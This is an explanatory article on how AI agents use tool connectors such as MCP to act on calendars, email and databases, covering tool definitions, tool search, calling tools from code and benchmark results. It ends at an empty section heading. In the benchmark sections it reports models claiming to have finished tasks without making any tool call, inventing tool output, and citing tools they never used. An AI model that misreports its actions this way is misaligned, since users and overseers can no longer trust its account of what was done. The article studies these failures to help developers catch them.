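# AI agents connected to email, calendars and databases: how tool calls work, how they fail and how to make them safe

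## What happens when an agent uses a connector

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model reads a request and writes either an answer or an instruction to take some action. The software carries out the action, adds the result to the model's input, and runs the model again. Each available action, such as "create event" or "search email", is called a tool and has a name, a description and a list of inputs. A connector is a set of tools for one outside service, such as a calendar, a mailbox or a customer database, together with the sign-in that lets the tools use that service.

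A model acts on a calendar only through a separate program. The model produces text, and a tool call is a piece of that text in a fixed format that names one tool and its inputs. The separate program either runs the call or rejects it. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the sequence. Claude returns a structured call, the developer's application performs the operation and sends back the result, and Claude continues from there. Some tools, such as web search, run on Anthropic's own machines, but a program still does the searching. Developers can put checks, limits and approval prompts between the request and the action. Because a separate program performs the action, a model's statement that it has sent an email doesn't prove that the email was sent.

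A read action only fetches information, while a write action changes something in the outside system, such as moving a meeting, saving a draft or deleting a database row. Google's setup guide for agent developers makes the same distinction, with searching email and listing events in one group and drafting email, uploading files and scheduling meetings in the other. The agent can usually search again after a mistaken read, but after a mistaken write somebody may have to undo a change that other people have already seen.

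Suppose that on Monday 7 December 2026 a user asks an office assistant to move this week's meeting with Dana to Thursday afternoon, email the attendees and update the client record. The assistant has connectors for the calendar, the mailbox and the firm's client database. It needs about five tool calls to carry out the request.

### The first call, step by step

Many assistants reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that AI applications use to list and call tools. In MCP, the host is the AI application, here the office assistant. The server is the program that offers the tools, and it usually turns tool calls into operations on an existing service such as Google Calendar. The client is the part of the host that communicates with one server, so an assistant connected to three servers runs three clients.

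Before anything else the client asks the server what it offers, with a request named `tools/list`. The server returns a definition of each tool. The form comes from Model Context Protocol's *Tools*, the part of the specification that governs tool calls. The example here is a shortened version of `list_events`, a calendar tool from Google's *MCP Tools Reference*:

```json
{
  "name": "list_events",
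  "description": "Returns events on the given calendar.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "startTime": { "type": "string", "description": "Start of period, local time" },
      "endTime": { "type": "string", "description": "End of period, local time" },
      "fullText": { "type": "string", "description": "Words to look for" }
    }
  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": true }
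}
```

The `inputSchema` is a machine-readable description of the inputs the tool accepts and their types. The last line is the server's own statement that the tool only reads. A server may offer users different tools depending on what their sign-in permits. The tool list comes with a time limit, and the client can reuse its copy until that limit expires.

The host then places the definitions alongside the user's message in the model's context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. Anthropic charges for tool names, descriptions and schemas as it does for any other input, and for Claude Opus 5.5 it adds a standing instruction of 286 tokens (word fragments) that enables tool use.

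Now the model runs. By default, according to Anthropic, Claude chooses on each turn between answering directly and calling a tool, and it calls one when the request matches the tool's description and the answer is not already in the context. Nothing in the context gives the time of Dana's meeting or the identifier under which the calendar stores it, so the sensible first call is a search. Model vendors each have their own format for the call. The host translates it into an MCP request:

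```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "list_events",
    "arguments": {
      "startTime": "2026-12-07T00:00:00",
      "endTime": "2026-12-12T00:00:00",
      "fullText": "Dana"
    },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": { "name": "office-assistant", "version": "1.0" },
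      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

Before sending it, the host can check that the tool exists, that the inputs fit the schema, and whether a person has to approve the call. The client sends the request along with the user's credentials. The server does its own checking of inputs and access, queries the calendar and returns a result:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
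  "id": 2,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      { "type": "text", "text": "1 event: ev_48c1, Contract review, Tue 8 Dec 10:00" }
    ],
    "structuredContent": {
      "events": [
        {
          "id": "ev_48c1",
          "summary": "Contract review",
          "start": { "dateTime": "2026-12-08T10:00:00Z" },
          "attendees": [ { "email": "dana@client.example" }, { "email": "lee@firm.example" } ]
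        }
      ]
    },
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The result contains the same information twice, as plain text and as structured data that a program can check against a schema. If the search had failed, the result would have contained an error message instead of the event. The host adds the result to the context window and runs the model again. This repeats until the model writes an answer without a tool call.

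### The model carries the identifiers

The second call moves the meeting with Google's `update_event` tool. According to Google's *MCP Tools Reference*, the only required input is the event's identifier, which the agent has to find with an earlier call. The model copies `ev_48c1` from the first result and adds a new start time. If only the start changes, the server keeps the meeting's length. The user said only "Thursday afternoon", so 14:00 would be a guess unless the model asks first. By default, the tool also emails all attendees about the change, so if the agent then writes to them as the user asked, they hear about the move twice.

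| Call | Kind | What the model must bring to it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the meeting | Read | Dana's name and the week, from the user's message |
| 2. Move the meeting | Write | Event identifier from call 1; the new time |
| 3. Write the email | Write | Attendees' addresses from call 1; the time that call 2 returned |
| 4. Find the client record | Read | Dana's name or company |
| 5. Update the client record | Write | Record identifier from call 4; the time that call 2 returned |

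Since the revision of 28 July 2026, the protocol no longer links these calls to one another. Under the previous revision, the client and server began with a handshake, and the server could issue a session ID that the client repeated on every later request. In practice, this meant that the operator had to either send each client's requests to the same machine or keep a shared store of sessions. The new revision removes both the handshake and the session, according to the Model Context Protocol changelog. Each request now carries its protocol version and the client's capabilities in its `_meta` block, as in the call above, so any copy of the server can handle it. This design is called stateless because the server doesn't have to keep a record of earlier requests, although the calendar still stores its events.

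The same principle applies when a server needs more input from the user during a call. The server ends the call with a result of type `input_required`, and the client sends the original call again with the answer attached.

Some services need to keep things between calls, such as an open database transaction or a half-filled shopping basket. For these the specification recommends a handle. One tool creates the basket and returns an identifier, which the model supplies as an ordinary input to every later call. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol argue, from experience and without measurements, that this is often better than a hidden session because the model can see the identifiers and combine them across tools. However, the model has to keep track of the identifiers, and if it drops one or copies the wrong one, it will send a well-formed request about the wrong thing. InfoQ's *Stateless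 MCP Removes Session Affinity Requirements for AWS Server Deployments* (2026) points out that the move to a stateless protocol makes it simpler to run many servers but shifts the handling of state, retries and repeated actions to other layers. Whoever builds the connector or the host has to handle those.

### From research models to a shared protocol

Language models were calling tools a few years before MCP existed. In 2021 OpenAI trained WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that issued text commands to a web browser. ReAct, a 2022 method from Princeton and Google researchers, had models alternate between written reasoning and actions, and in 2023 Meta's Toolformer learned to insert calls to a calculator or a search engine into its own text. Function calling reached commercial products the same year, when OpenAI let developers describe functions to its models and receive structured calls in return.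 But each vendor had its own format, so a developer with several AI applications and several services could end up writing a connector for every pair. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 to replace these separate connectors with one standard, and OpenAI adopted it in March 2025. In December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation fund it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) counts the stateless revision of July 2026 as the protocol's fifth release.

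### Where products stand at the end of 2026

The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users made 98 times as many MCP tool calls in August 2026 as in January. The foundation has an interest in the protocol's success, and the ratio doesn't show the starting volume, though a small base alone is unlikely to explain such a large rise. Interest in MCP had dipped before that. In 2025, the developer Simon Willison concluded that an agent with a command line could do most of what MCP did, and more flexibly. In *Stateless MCP has recaptured my interest (and inspired mcp-explorer and datasette-mcp)* (2026), he says he came back to MCP because a command line with internet access is risky and MCP tools are easier to audit and control.

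Connectors in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software, could once only read from outside applications. Microsoft's *Turn Copilot insights into action with connector write capabilities* (2026) announced on 9 November that, in Copilot Chat and Cowork, they could now also create, update and delete information in those applications. Published dates for this change differ. Heil (2026), in *Copilot Cowork Governance*, dates the start of the rollout to early October, while KBY Technologies' *Copilot Federated Connectors Write and Delete Data* cites a release note of 1 December. Microsoft counts hundreds of connectors, and its examples include creating work items in the issue tracker Jira and updating pages in Notion. By default, Copilot asks the user before each write.

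Google opened a preview of its own MCP servers for Workspace, its office suite, to developers in May. On 24 November, it made them generally available for Gmail, Drive, Docs, Sheets, Slides, Calendar, Chat and Tasks (*Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control*, 2026). From 1 February 2027, Google will require outside agents to reach Workspace data through these servers or its command-line tool. Agents that an organisation uses internally will be exempt.

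The servers allow different actions. The Calendar server can create, move and delete events, but Google's *MCP Reference* for Gmail lists a tool that creates drafts and none that sends them. Smith (2026) points out in *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers* that sending tools exist, but Google reserves them for partners. Anthropic advertises sending, replying and forwarding in its Workspace connector for Claude. The same request can therefore lead to a sent email with one connector and an unsent draft with another at the third call in the example. If an assistant using the public Gmail server reports "I've emailed the attendees", it is wrong, even if every call succeeded.

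### Why long tasks are fragile

For Dana's meeting to end up in the right place, with the right people informed, the host must offer the right tools and the sign-in must permit their use. Each of the five calls then involves four steps, for a total of twenty. The model must pick the right tool and fill in the right inputs, the service must carry out the whole action, and the model must read the result correctly.

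Suppose each step succeeds 98% of the time and that the steps are independent, so that a failure in one makes a failure in another neither more nor less likely. The chance that all twenty succeed is then

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67,

which means that about one request in three goes wrong somewhere. At 99% per step the figure is 82%. To get the whole task right 95% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.7% of the time.

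Real steps are not independent. If the first call finds a meeting with a different Dana, the agent moves the wrong event, writes to the wrong people and probably enters the wrong date in the client record. An expired sign-in stops every call to that service at once. For the same average failure rate per step, clustered failures ruin fewer runs than scattered ones. With twenty steps that each succeed 98% of the time, the share of runs with no failure can be anywhere from 60%, if no two failures ever occur in the same run, to 98%, if all twenty steps always fail together. Assuming independence gives 67%, which is near the bottom of that range and so a rather pessimistic estimate for a task whose failures have common causes.

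Agents can also repair some of their mistakes. An agent that notices and corrects half of its failed steps in effect raises the success rate of each step from 98% to 99%, and that of the whole task from 67% to 82%. But some mistakes are hard to notice. A failed search may return an error message, while an update to the wrong client's record is reported as a success. Some repairs are also only partial. An agent that moved the wrong meeting to Thursday can move it back to Tuesday, but the attendees have already been emailed the wrong day.

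## Describing tools so that the model picks the right one

The model relies on text written by the connector's developer to pick a tool and fill in its inputs. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Docs to Descriptions* that the model receives a tool's name, description and input schema but not its code. If a calendar tool's description doesn't mention that the tool emails the attendees, the model may have no way of knowing this before it makes the call.

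A tool's name and description mostly determine whether the model picks it. The input schema guides how the model fills in the call, and each input can have its own description. Some systems also accept complete sample calls as examples. An MCP tool definition can include an output schema that describes the results.

If a tool's description is vague, the model may call nothing even though the right tool is available. If two descriptions overlap, it may call the wrong tool. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) adds that models may invent tool use or misread results when input types are missing or outputs are badly formatted.

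The model's choice also depends on the other tools in the list. The model in effect compares every name and description with the request, so a new tool can take requests from an old one that nobody has changed (tianpan.co, *The Dependency Bomb in Your Tool Catalog*, 2026). If the office assistant gains a project tracker with a tool described as "Updates a meeting, task or deadline", some requests to move a meeting may go to the tracker. In *Tool-space Interference*, Easterbrook and Payne use that term for cases where adding a reasonable tool makes an agent worse at the whole task.

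### Rewriting a calendar tool

The following definition is valid, but it leaves the model to guess almost everything:

```json
{
  "name": "update",
  "description": "Updates an item.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "id": { "type": "string" },
      "time": { "type": "string" },
      "length": { "type": "number" },
      "notify": { "type": "string" }
    }
  }
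}
```

Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, published in November 2025, describes the same problem in a support-ticket tool. A due date of type "string" could be `2024-11-06`, `Nov 6, 2024` or a full timestamp, and a user's identifier could be `USR-12345` or just `12345`. The schema allows all of these, but the service behind the tool may reject some of them.

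A better version of the calendar tool does one job and spells out its conventions:

```json
{
  "name": "calendar_move_event",
  "description": "Moves one existing calendar event to a new start time. For a new meeting, use calendar_create_event. Get the event's ID from calendar_list_events first. Emails all attendees unless notifyAttendees is false.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
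      "eventId": {
        "type": "string",
        "pattern": "^ev_[0-9a-z]+$",
        "description": "ID from calendar_list_events, e.g. ev_48c1. Not the title."
      },
      "newStart": {
        "type": "string",
        "pattern": "^\\d{4}-\\d{2}-\\d{2}T\\d{2}:\\d{2}:00$",
        "description": "Local start time, e.g. 2026-12-10T14:00:00."
      },
      "timeZone": {
        "type": "string",
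        "description": "Time zone of newStart, e.g. Europe/Berlin."
      },
      "durationMinutes": {
        "type": "integer",
        "description": "Leave out to keep the current length."
      },
      "notifyAttendees": {
        "type": "boolean",
        "description": "Default true. Set to false if you will email the attendees yourself."
      }
    },
    "required": ["eventId", "newStart", "timeZone"],
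    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "outputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "eventId": { "type": "string" },
      "start": { "type": "string" },
      "end": { "type": "string" },
      "attendees": { "type": "array", "items": { "type": "string" } }
    },
    "required": ["eventId", "start", "end", "attendees"]
  }
}
```

| Change | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| A specific name | The model uses the tool to change a client record |
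| A pointer to the tool for new meetings | The model creates a second meeting on Thursday and leaves the old one on Tuesday |
| One date format, with a sample | The model sends 10/12/2026 and the server reads it as 12 October |
| A required time zone | The server assumes UTC, and a meeting meant for 14:00 in Berlin appears at 15:00 |
| A pattern and a source for the identifier | The model sends "Contract review" or makes up an ID |
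| A stated meaning for a missing duration | The model fills in 60 and lengthens a half-hour meeting |
| A stated default for notifications | The attendees hear about the move twice |
| No additional inputs | The model adds a "room" input, the server ignores it, and the agent reports a room change |
| An output schema | The model looks for the new time under the wrong field name |

Tool descriptions can't supply all the information the model needs for a call. For example, the model can only fill in the time zone and work out which date "Thursday" means if the host puts the user's time zone and today's date in the context.

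Worked examples help where a schema can't express a convention, such as which optional inputs belong together. MCP's tool definition has no field for sample calls, but Anthropic's own interface accepts them as `input_examples`:

```json
"input_examples": [
  {
    "eventId": "ev_48c1",
    "newStart": "2026-12-10T14:00:00",
    "timeZone": "Europe/Berlin"
  },
  {
    "eventId": "ev_7d20",
    "newStart": "2026-12-11T09:30:00",
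    "timeZone": "Europe/Berlin",
    "durationMinutes": 45,
    "notifyAttendees": false
  }
]
```

In Anthropic's internal tests of its own product, worked examples raised accuracy on complex inputs from 72% to 90%. The announcement doesn't name the model or give the number of tasks. The outside tests below cover only tool search and code, so they don't confirm this figure. Anthropic recommends one to five examples per tool, with realistic values, and only where the schema leaves the correct usage unclear.

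### How good published descriptions are

Wang and colleagues collected 10,831 public MCP servers in March 2025 and used the language model gpt-4o-mini to compare each tool's description with its code. They sorted the mismatches into 18 kinds of defect. The most common was a repeated tool name, with 7,894 cases, or about 73% of the collection, though a repeated name does no harm until somebody connects two servers that share it. Another 3,449 cases described an input wrongly, 3,093 didn't describe what the tool returns, 2,972 didn't explain when to use the tool, and 773 left out side effects. These counts depend on how well gpt-4o-mini read the code.

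To find out which defects matter, the researchers wrote good and poor versions of the descriptions for ten servers and sent 100 requests to each. They replaced the tool names with random identifiers so that only the descriptions could influence the choice. Clearly stating what the tool does and when to use it raised the selection rate from 6.2% to 17.8%. Accurate descriptions of behaviour and inputs raised it from 7.1% to 15.9%, and complete information from 8.4% to 14.3%. Cutting clutter raised it only from 9.1% to 10.6%. The statement of purpose mattered most for short requests such as "Read file", while completeness mattered more for detailed ones.

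The paper then tested ten groups of five real servers that did the same job, with the descriptions of one server in each group rewritten. The model picked the rewritten server 72% of the time. The paper compares this with the 20% expected from random choice, not with how often the model picked the same server before the rewrite. The model was again gpt-4o-mini, which dates from 2024, and newer models may be less easily swayed. The test measured only which server the model chose, not whether the task then succeeded. A well-written description can also lead a model to call a poor or malicious tool.

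### When two servers use the same name

Microsoft Research's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era*, as cited by tianpan.co, found 775 tools with colliding names, including a tool called `search` on 32 servers. A user of the code editor Cursor reported one such collision on its forum, in *MCP Tools Name Collision Causing Cross-Service Tool Call Failures*. The user had connected GitHub and the note-taking program Obsidian, which both offered `get_file_contents`. Requests for a note went to GitHub's tool, which rejected them because they lacked the repository owner's name.

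That user at least got an error. If both tools had accepted the same inputs, the call would have succeeded in the wrong service. In the example request, a client database and a mailing-list service might both offer `update_contact`, and the agent could save the new meeting date in the mailing list and report success.

Under the Model Context Protocol specification, tool names should be unique within a server but can repeat across servers. A host that combines several servers should therefore distinguish their tools, for instance by prefixing each name with a server identifier, as in `crm.update_contact`. The host should choose that identifier because two servers can report the same server name.

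### How many tools to make out of one service

A calendar connector could offer a separate tool for each small operation, such as changing the start time, changing the title or adding an attendee. The model then has more tools to choose from and more calls to string together. The connector could instead offer a single `calendar` tool with an `action` input, which makes the choice trivial but requires more complicated inputs for every call.

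*MCP-GRANITE Benchmark* (Paschalides, Symeonides and colleagues, 2026) tested this trade-off with 81 tasks in nine areas, such as smart homes, warehouses and healthcare. Each area had four sets of tools built on the same underlying program. Nine models with 268 million to 20.9 billion parameters attempted every task three times with each set, for a total of 8,748 runs.

| Tools per area | Tasks completed | Inputs correct | Runs without any tool call |
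|---|---|---|---|
| 8–10, one per operation | 42% | 20% | 10.2% |
| 4, one per kind of task | 49% | 40% | 10.7% |
| 2, one for reading and one for writing | 42% | 38% | 14.6% |
| 1 for everything | 36% | 26% | 28.2% |

Eight of the nine models did best when given four tools. With that set, the model with 3.2 billion parameters completed 61% of tasks, compared with 44% for the largest model, although many of the largest model's runs failed because of malformed calls. With a single tool, more than a quarter of runs ended without a tool call, and in some of those the model reported that it had finished the job.

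Four tools may have worked best partly because some of them did several steps at once. In the paper's smart-home example, the reference solution takes three calls with the set of four, eight with single-operation tools, and five with either of the smaller sets. The models were also small and compressed, and they ran on one modest graphics card with simulated services behind the tools. Large commercial models may work well with any of the four designs. The result supports building tools around whole jobs, such as "move a meeting", but it doesn't show that four is the right number for every service. Separate tools for reading and writing also make it possible to allow one and block the other.

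### Large libraries and tool search

Every tool definition takes up space in the context window. In an example Anthropic gave in November 2025, the definitions of 58 tools from five servers take up about 55,000 tokens before the agent starts work. GitHub's 35 tools account for 26,000 tokens and Slack's 11 for 21,000, so a Slack definition is on average more than twice as long as a GitHub one. Anthropic has seen definitions reach 134,000 tokens in its own systems.

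The model receives the definitions again on every run. The request about Dana needs five calls and therefore six runs, so the model reads 330,000 tokens of definitions for a task whose content fits on a page. Most vendors store the unchanged beginning of the input and charge less for reusing it. Microsoft's *Tool search* puts the discount at about 90%, which would reduce the cost to that of about 82,500 ordinary tokens. The stored definitions still take up space in the context window.

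Offering more tools can also reduce accuracy. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) cites two studies in which models called functions less accurately as the catalogue grew or gained similar tools. Anthropic's current documentation, *Tool search tool*, states that Claude gets worse at picking the right tool when it has more than 30 to 50 to choose from.

Tool search avoids loading every tool definition at the start. The developer marks most tools as deferred, and the model begins with only a search tool and a few definitions that it uses often. When it needs another tool, it searches the names and descriptions, and the system adds the full definitions of the best matches to the context. Anthropic offers two kinds of search. One matches text patterns, and the other uses BM25, a standard formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight.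 In Anthropic's example, the starting context falls from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. Tool search adds an extra step before the first call to a deferred tool.

The approach has spread since then. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that several of them used it by July 2026. OpenAI's Codex defers MCP tools by default, while an agent called Hermes does so only when the definitions would fill more than 10% of the context window.

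Vendors testing their own products have reported different effects of tool search on accuracy. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that tool search raised accuracy on internal tests with large tool libraries from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. The smaller gain for the newer model suggests that stronger models cope better with a long list of tools. OpenAI added tool search with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. According to VentureBeat, in OpenAI's test on 250 tasks with 36 servers, tool search reduced token use by 47% and left accuracy unchanged. In Microsoft's tests, accuracy was lower with search than with the full catalogue, even after the company improved the searchable text.

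Outside tests suggest that the search step often misses the right tool. Arcade.dev, which sells tools for agents, loaded 4,027 tools into Anthropic's beta and tried 25 everyday requests. The right tool appeared in the results for 14 requests with pattern search and for 16 with BM25. Searches found the tool for creating a Google Calendar event but missed `Gmail_SendEmail` for a request to send an email. With so few requests, the true rate for BM25 could plausibly be from about 45% to 80%. Stacklok, which makes a competing product, found the right tool in 48% of Anthropic's search results and in 98% of its own. Both companies benefit from a poor result for Anthropic, but Microsoft's figures for its own search are no better. On a public benchmark with more than 44,000 tools, its first ten results contained 40% to 46% of the tools that the requests needed.

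Microsoft lets developers attach extra search terms to a tool, so that a search for "dashboard" or "sales report" can find a tool called `execute_query`. Tuning these terms raised accuracy on whole tasks by about 55%, to within about 4% of the full-catalogue result. If both figures are relative, accuracy with the untuned search was only about 62% of the full-catalogue result. Microsoft also keeps frequently used tools permanently loaded, and Anthropic advises doing this for the three to five most used. For the office assistant, that would cover finding and moving events and sending email.

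An independent test by Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, shows why very large tool libraries need search. With 2,000 tools, the definitions didn't fit into the model's context window, so the agent failed all ten tasks. An agent that searched for tools and called them from code solved nine. Searching also needs a limit. In one early design, the agent could keep asking for more tools, and some tasks reached 23 calls and 900,000 tokens. A different fallback that allowed at most two such requests cut the average time per task from 223 seconds to 16.

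### Calling tools from code

Tool search reduces the space that definitions take up, but results can take up even more. Anthropic's example is the question of which team members exceeded their travel budget in the third quarter. With ordinary calls, the model fetches a list of 20 people and then each person's expenses. About 2,000 expense items enter its context, and it has to add them up itself. Alternatively, the model can write a short program that calls the tools. A simplified version looks like this:

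```python
over = []
for person in get_team_members("engineering"):
    items = get_expenses(person["id"], "Q3")
    spent = sum(item["amount"] for item in items)
    limit = get_budget_by_level(person["level"])["travel_limit"]
    if spent > limit:
        over.append((person["name"], spent, limit))
print(over)
```

The program runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access. Whenever it calls a tool, it pauses while the developer's application carries out the call and returns the result. Only the line the program prints enters the model's context. The application still receives every call separately and can check it.

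Anthropic found that average token use on complex research tasks fell 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. The saving in the budget example would be much larger. Accuracy on an internal test of finding information rose only from 25.6% to 28.5%.

Rai's later test found larger savings, with code using 70% to 90% fewer tokens than ordinary MCP calls. Rai planned the analysis in advance and tested three openly available models on 119 tasks with 42 simulated tools. With code, the share of tasks solved rose from 86% to 99% for Qwen3.8 and from 36% to 56% for Nemotron 3 Nano. Gemma 4's change from 87% to 89% could be due to chance.

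These results depended on descriptions of what each tool returns. When Rai removed them, Gemma's success rate with code fell from 89% to 66% and Nemotron's from 56% to 16%, both lower than with ordinary calls. Qwen's barely changed. A model that writes a program has to know the field names before it sees any results, so a missing output description hurts performance more than it does with ordinary calls. Rai wrote the descriptions by hand, so the test doesn't show how much the output schemas of real servers would help.

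Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, compared ordinary tool calls with code on 14 commercial models, and 11 did at least as well with code. The other three were older or smaller OpenAI models, whose programs often crashed because of incorrect line breaks. GPT-4o's score fell from 82% with ordinary calls to 55% with code. Code also helped when a task needed many calls at once. Claude Sonnet 5 issued every call when a task needed up to 70, but at 100 it got no tasks right with ordinary calls and all of them right with code. The tools only returned their inputs, so the test measured whether models write the right calls, not whether they use real results well.

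When the model processes tool results with code, it doesn't read the intermediate data and so can't notice anything odd in it. The program above adds up every expense and compares the total with the travel limit. If one of the items is a laptop, the program counts it as travel spending, and the person can wrongly appear to be over budget. The printed line doesn't reveal the mistake. If the expense tool returns only the first 50 items, someone who overspent may be missing from the list. A model that read the items might have caught either problem, though it might also have missed it among 2,000 items.

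The model also can't change its plan until the program stops. In the request about Dana, a program could find two matching meetings, take the first, move it and email its attendees before the model runs again. Patel and colleagues observed a related risk in tasks where one call needed the result of another. Models worked out the intermediate value themselves instead of taking it from the tool. This gives the right answer for the circumference of a circle, but a model would have to make up an event identifier.

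Code therefore suits tasks that read a lot of data when the model doesn't need the details to make its decision. Anthropic's interface lets developers choose which tools a program may call, so they can allow searches but not sending email. A program can also print how many items it processed, which identifiers it used and anything unexpected, then stop before the first write. Ordinary calls are better for Dana's meeting because the results are short and the model needs to check each one.

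### A checklist for a tool library

- Count the tokens that the definitions take up before the user has typed anything. Anthropic suggests tool search above 10,000 tokens, and Microsoft considers it worth testing above 10 to 15 tools.
- Give each definition to a colleague who hasn't seen the code. Ask what the tool changes, whom it notifies and what it returns. The model will have to guess whatever the colleague can't answer.
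- Put similar tools side by side and write down a request that should go to each. If people disagree about which tool fits, rewrite or merge them.
- List every tool name with all servers connected, and add prefixes where names repeat.
- For each text input, try to think of two formats that the schema would accept but the service would read differently.
- For each optional input, check that the definition explains what happens if the model leaves it out.
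- Compare the descriptions with the code after every release.
- If the agent uses tool search, collect real requests in users' own words and record how often the right tool appears in the results. Count these misses separately from cases where the model saw the right tool and chose another.
- If the agent calls tools from code, check that every tool it can use there has an accurate output description.
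- Repeat the same requests whenever someone adds or edits a tool, including requests for tools that nobody touched.

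## Checking a call before it runs

Even with well-described tools, a model can act when it should have asked, or send a correctly formed request about the wrong person's meeting. Every call passes through the host before it runs, so the host can stop some of these mistakes.

### How a model comes to call a tool

A model writes its reply one token at a time, and before each token it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A reply to the request about Dana could begin as a tool call, a question such as "What time on Thursday?" or a plain answer. The model's training, the instructions in its context and the developer's settings all affect how likely each beginning is. No separate program chooses between them.

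Developers train a model on example conversations that contain correct calls, then have it attempt tasks with tools and reward the attempts that succeed. Meta's Toolformer learned from calls it had inserted into ordinary text itself, after the researchers kept only those whose results made the next words easier to predict. Anthropic also trains Claude on the exact definitions of a few standard tools, such as a command line and a text editor. Claude has not practiced with a firm's own `calendar_move_event`, so it depends more on the tool's description.

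A sentence in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the host places before the user's message, can change how often a model calls tools. According to Anthropic, Claude calls tools more often when told "Use the tools to investigate before responding", and even more often when told "Always call a tool first before responding". With the second instruction, an office assistant might search the calendar when the user has only said thanks.

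If a request leaves out a required input, the model has to ask or guess. Anthropic gives the example of a weather tool that needs a location. When the user types only "What's the weather?", Claude may fill in New York and Fahrenheit. Anthropic's Opus models are much more likely than its Sonnet models to notice the missing input and ask, though the company doesn't guarantee it. The request about Dana also leaves out the start time. A developer can tell the assistant in the system prompt to ask, for instance by having it propose a time and wait for an answer whenever a client is attending.

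Developers can also take the choice away from the model. Anthropic's interface has a setting for this called `tool_choice`:

| Value | Effect | Possible use in the office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| `auto` | The model may call any tool or none | Most turns |
| `any` | The model must call a tool but can choose which | A turn that needs fresh data from the calendar or the client database |
| `tool` | The model must call the tool that the developer names | Searching the calendar at the start of a request to move a meeting |
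| `none` | The model can't call a tool | Writing the closing summary |

Forcing the model to call a tool can prevent the agent from asking the user a question first. If the developer forces `calendar_move_event` before the agent has searched the calendar, the model has to make up an event identifier. Another setting limits the model to one call per turn. Without it, the model can request several calls together, such as moving the meeting and emailing the attendees, and the email may go out even if the move fails.

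### Four ways to fail with a single tool

Soni (2026), in *ToolFailBench*, measured how often models call a tool when they should and then use what it returns. The benchmark has 1,000 tasks, 200 each from finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them the model needs a tool, and the tool returns a made-up value that contradicts what the model may remember from training, such as an unexpected share price. If the answer contains the remembered value, the model hasn't used the result. The other 250 tasks need no tool, and the model should answer directly. Soni distinguishes four failures:

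- Skipping a needed tool: the model makes no valid call.
- Ignoring a result: the model calls the tool, but its answer doesn't use the returned data.
- Inventing output: the model calls the tool and adds details, such as a filing date, that the result doesn't contain.
- Calling without need: the model calls a tool in one of the 250 tasks that need none.

Three raters labelled each run. One was a program with fixed rules that checked whether a call had taken place, whether the answer contained the returned value and whether it contained invented details. Such a program can mistake a correct paraphrase for a failure, so two language models, Qwen3.5-397B and GLM-4.7, labelled the same runs and the majority decided. The two models outvoted the program in 8.4% of cases. In the 1.5% where all three disagreed, the program's label counted.

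Soni ran 22 models and ranked 19. The best, xAI's Grok-4.3, used tools cleanly in 86.33% of the tasks that needed one. The table gives percentages for seven of the models.

| Model | Clean use | Skipped the tool | Ignored the result | Invented output | Called without need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3 | 11.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.7 | 12.1 | 4.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3 | 15.6 | 4.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
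| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79.1 | 14.2 | 5.5 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.0 | 18.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6 | 24.2 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 77.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3 | 20.6 | 30.4 | 1.6 | 98.4 |

Across all 19 models, the average failure rate on tasks that needed a tool was 25%, and 19 of those 25 percentage points came from models not calling the tool. A check on calls can't catch these failures, so the host has to compare its log of calls with the model's answer. The answer alone may not reveal the problem. Two small models that Soni left out of the ranking, glm-4-9b and mistral-7b, never made a clean call when they needed one, but some of their answers still cited a tool by name and gave plausible values. The software that reads the calls may have contributed to mistral-7b's failures.

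Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B are almost the same size and received the same prompts. Llama called a tool in 78% of the tasks that didn't require one, while Qwen never did. Soni concludes that avoiding unnecessary calls depends more on a model's family and training than on its size. Developers who switch models should therefore retest whether the assistant calls tools only when it should and doesn't miss calls it needs to make.

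The figure of 86.33% depends on the labelling, since the program alone gave Grok-4.3 only 80.67%. Grok's lead over the next two models could also be due to chance. Soni tested no Claude Opus model and only the small version of GPT-5.4, and both vendors have released stronger models since. Each task also has a single turn, and the model isn't allowed to make further calls after the tool returns its result. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how often a model would complete the five linked calls in the request about Dana, or recover from a mistake. Calendar work is easier than the benchmark's tasks in one respect, because a model has no remembered time for Dana's meeting that it could use instead of the real one.

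### Making every call fit the schema

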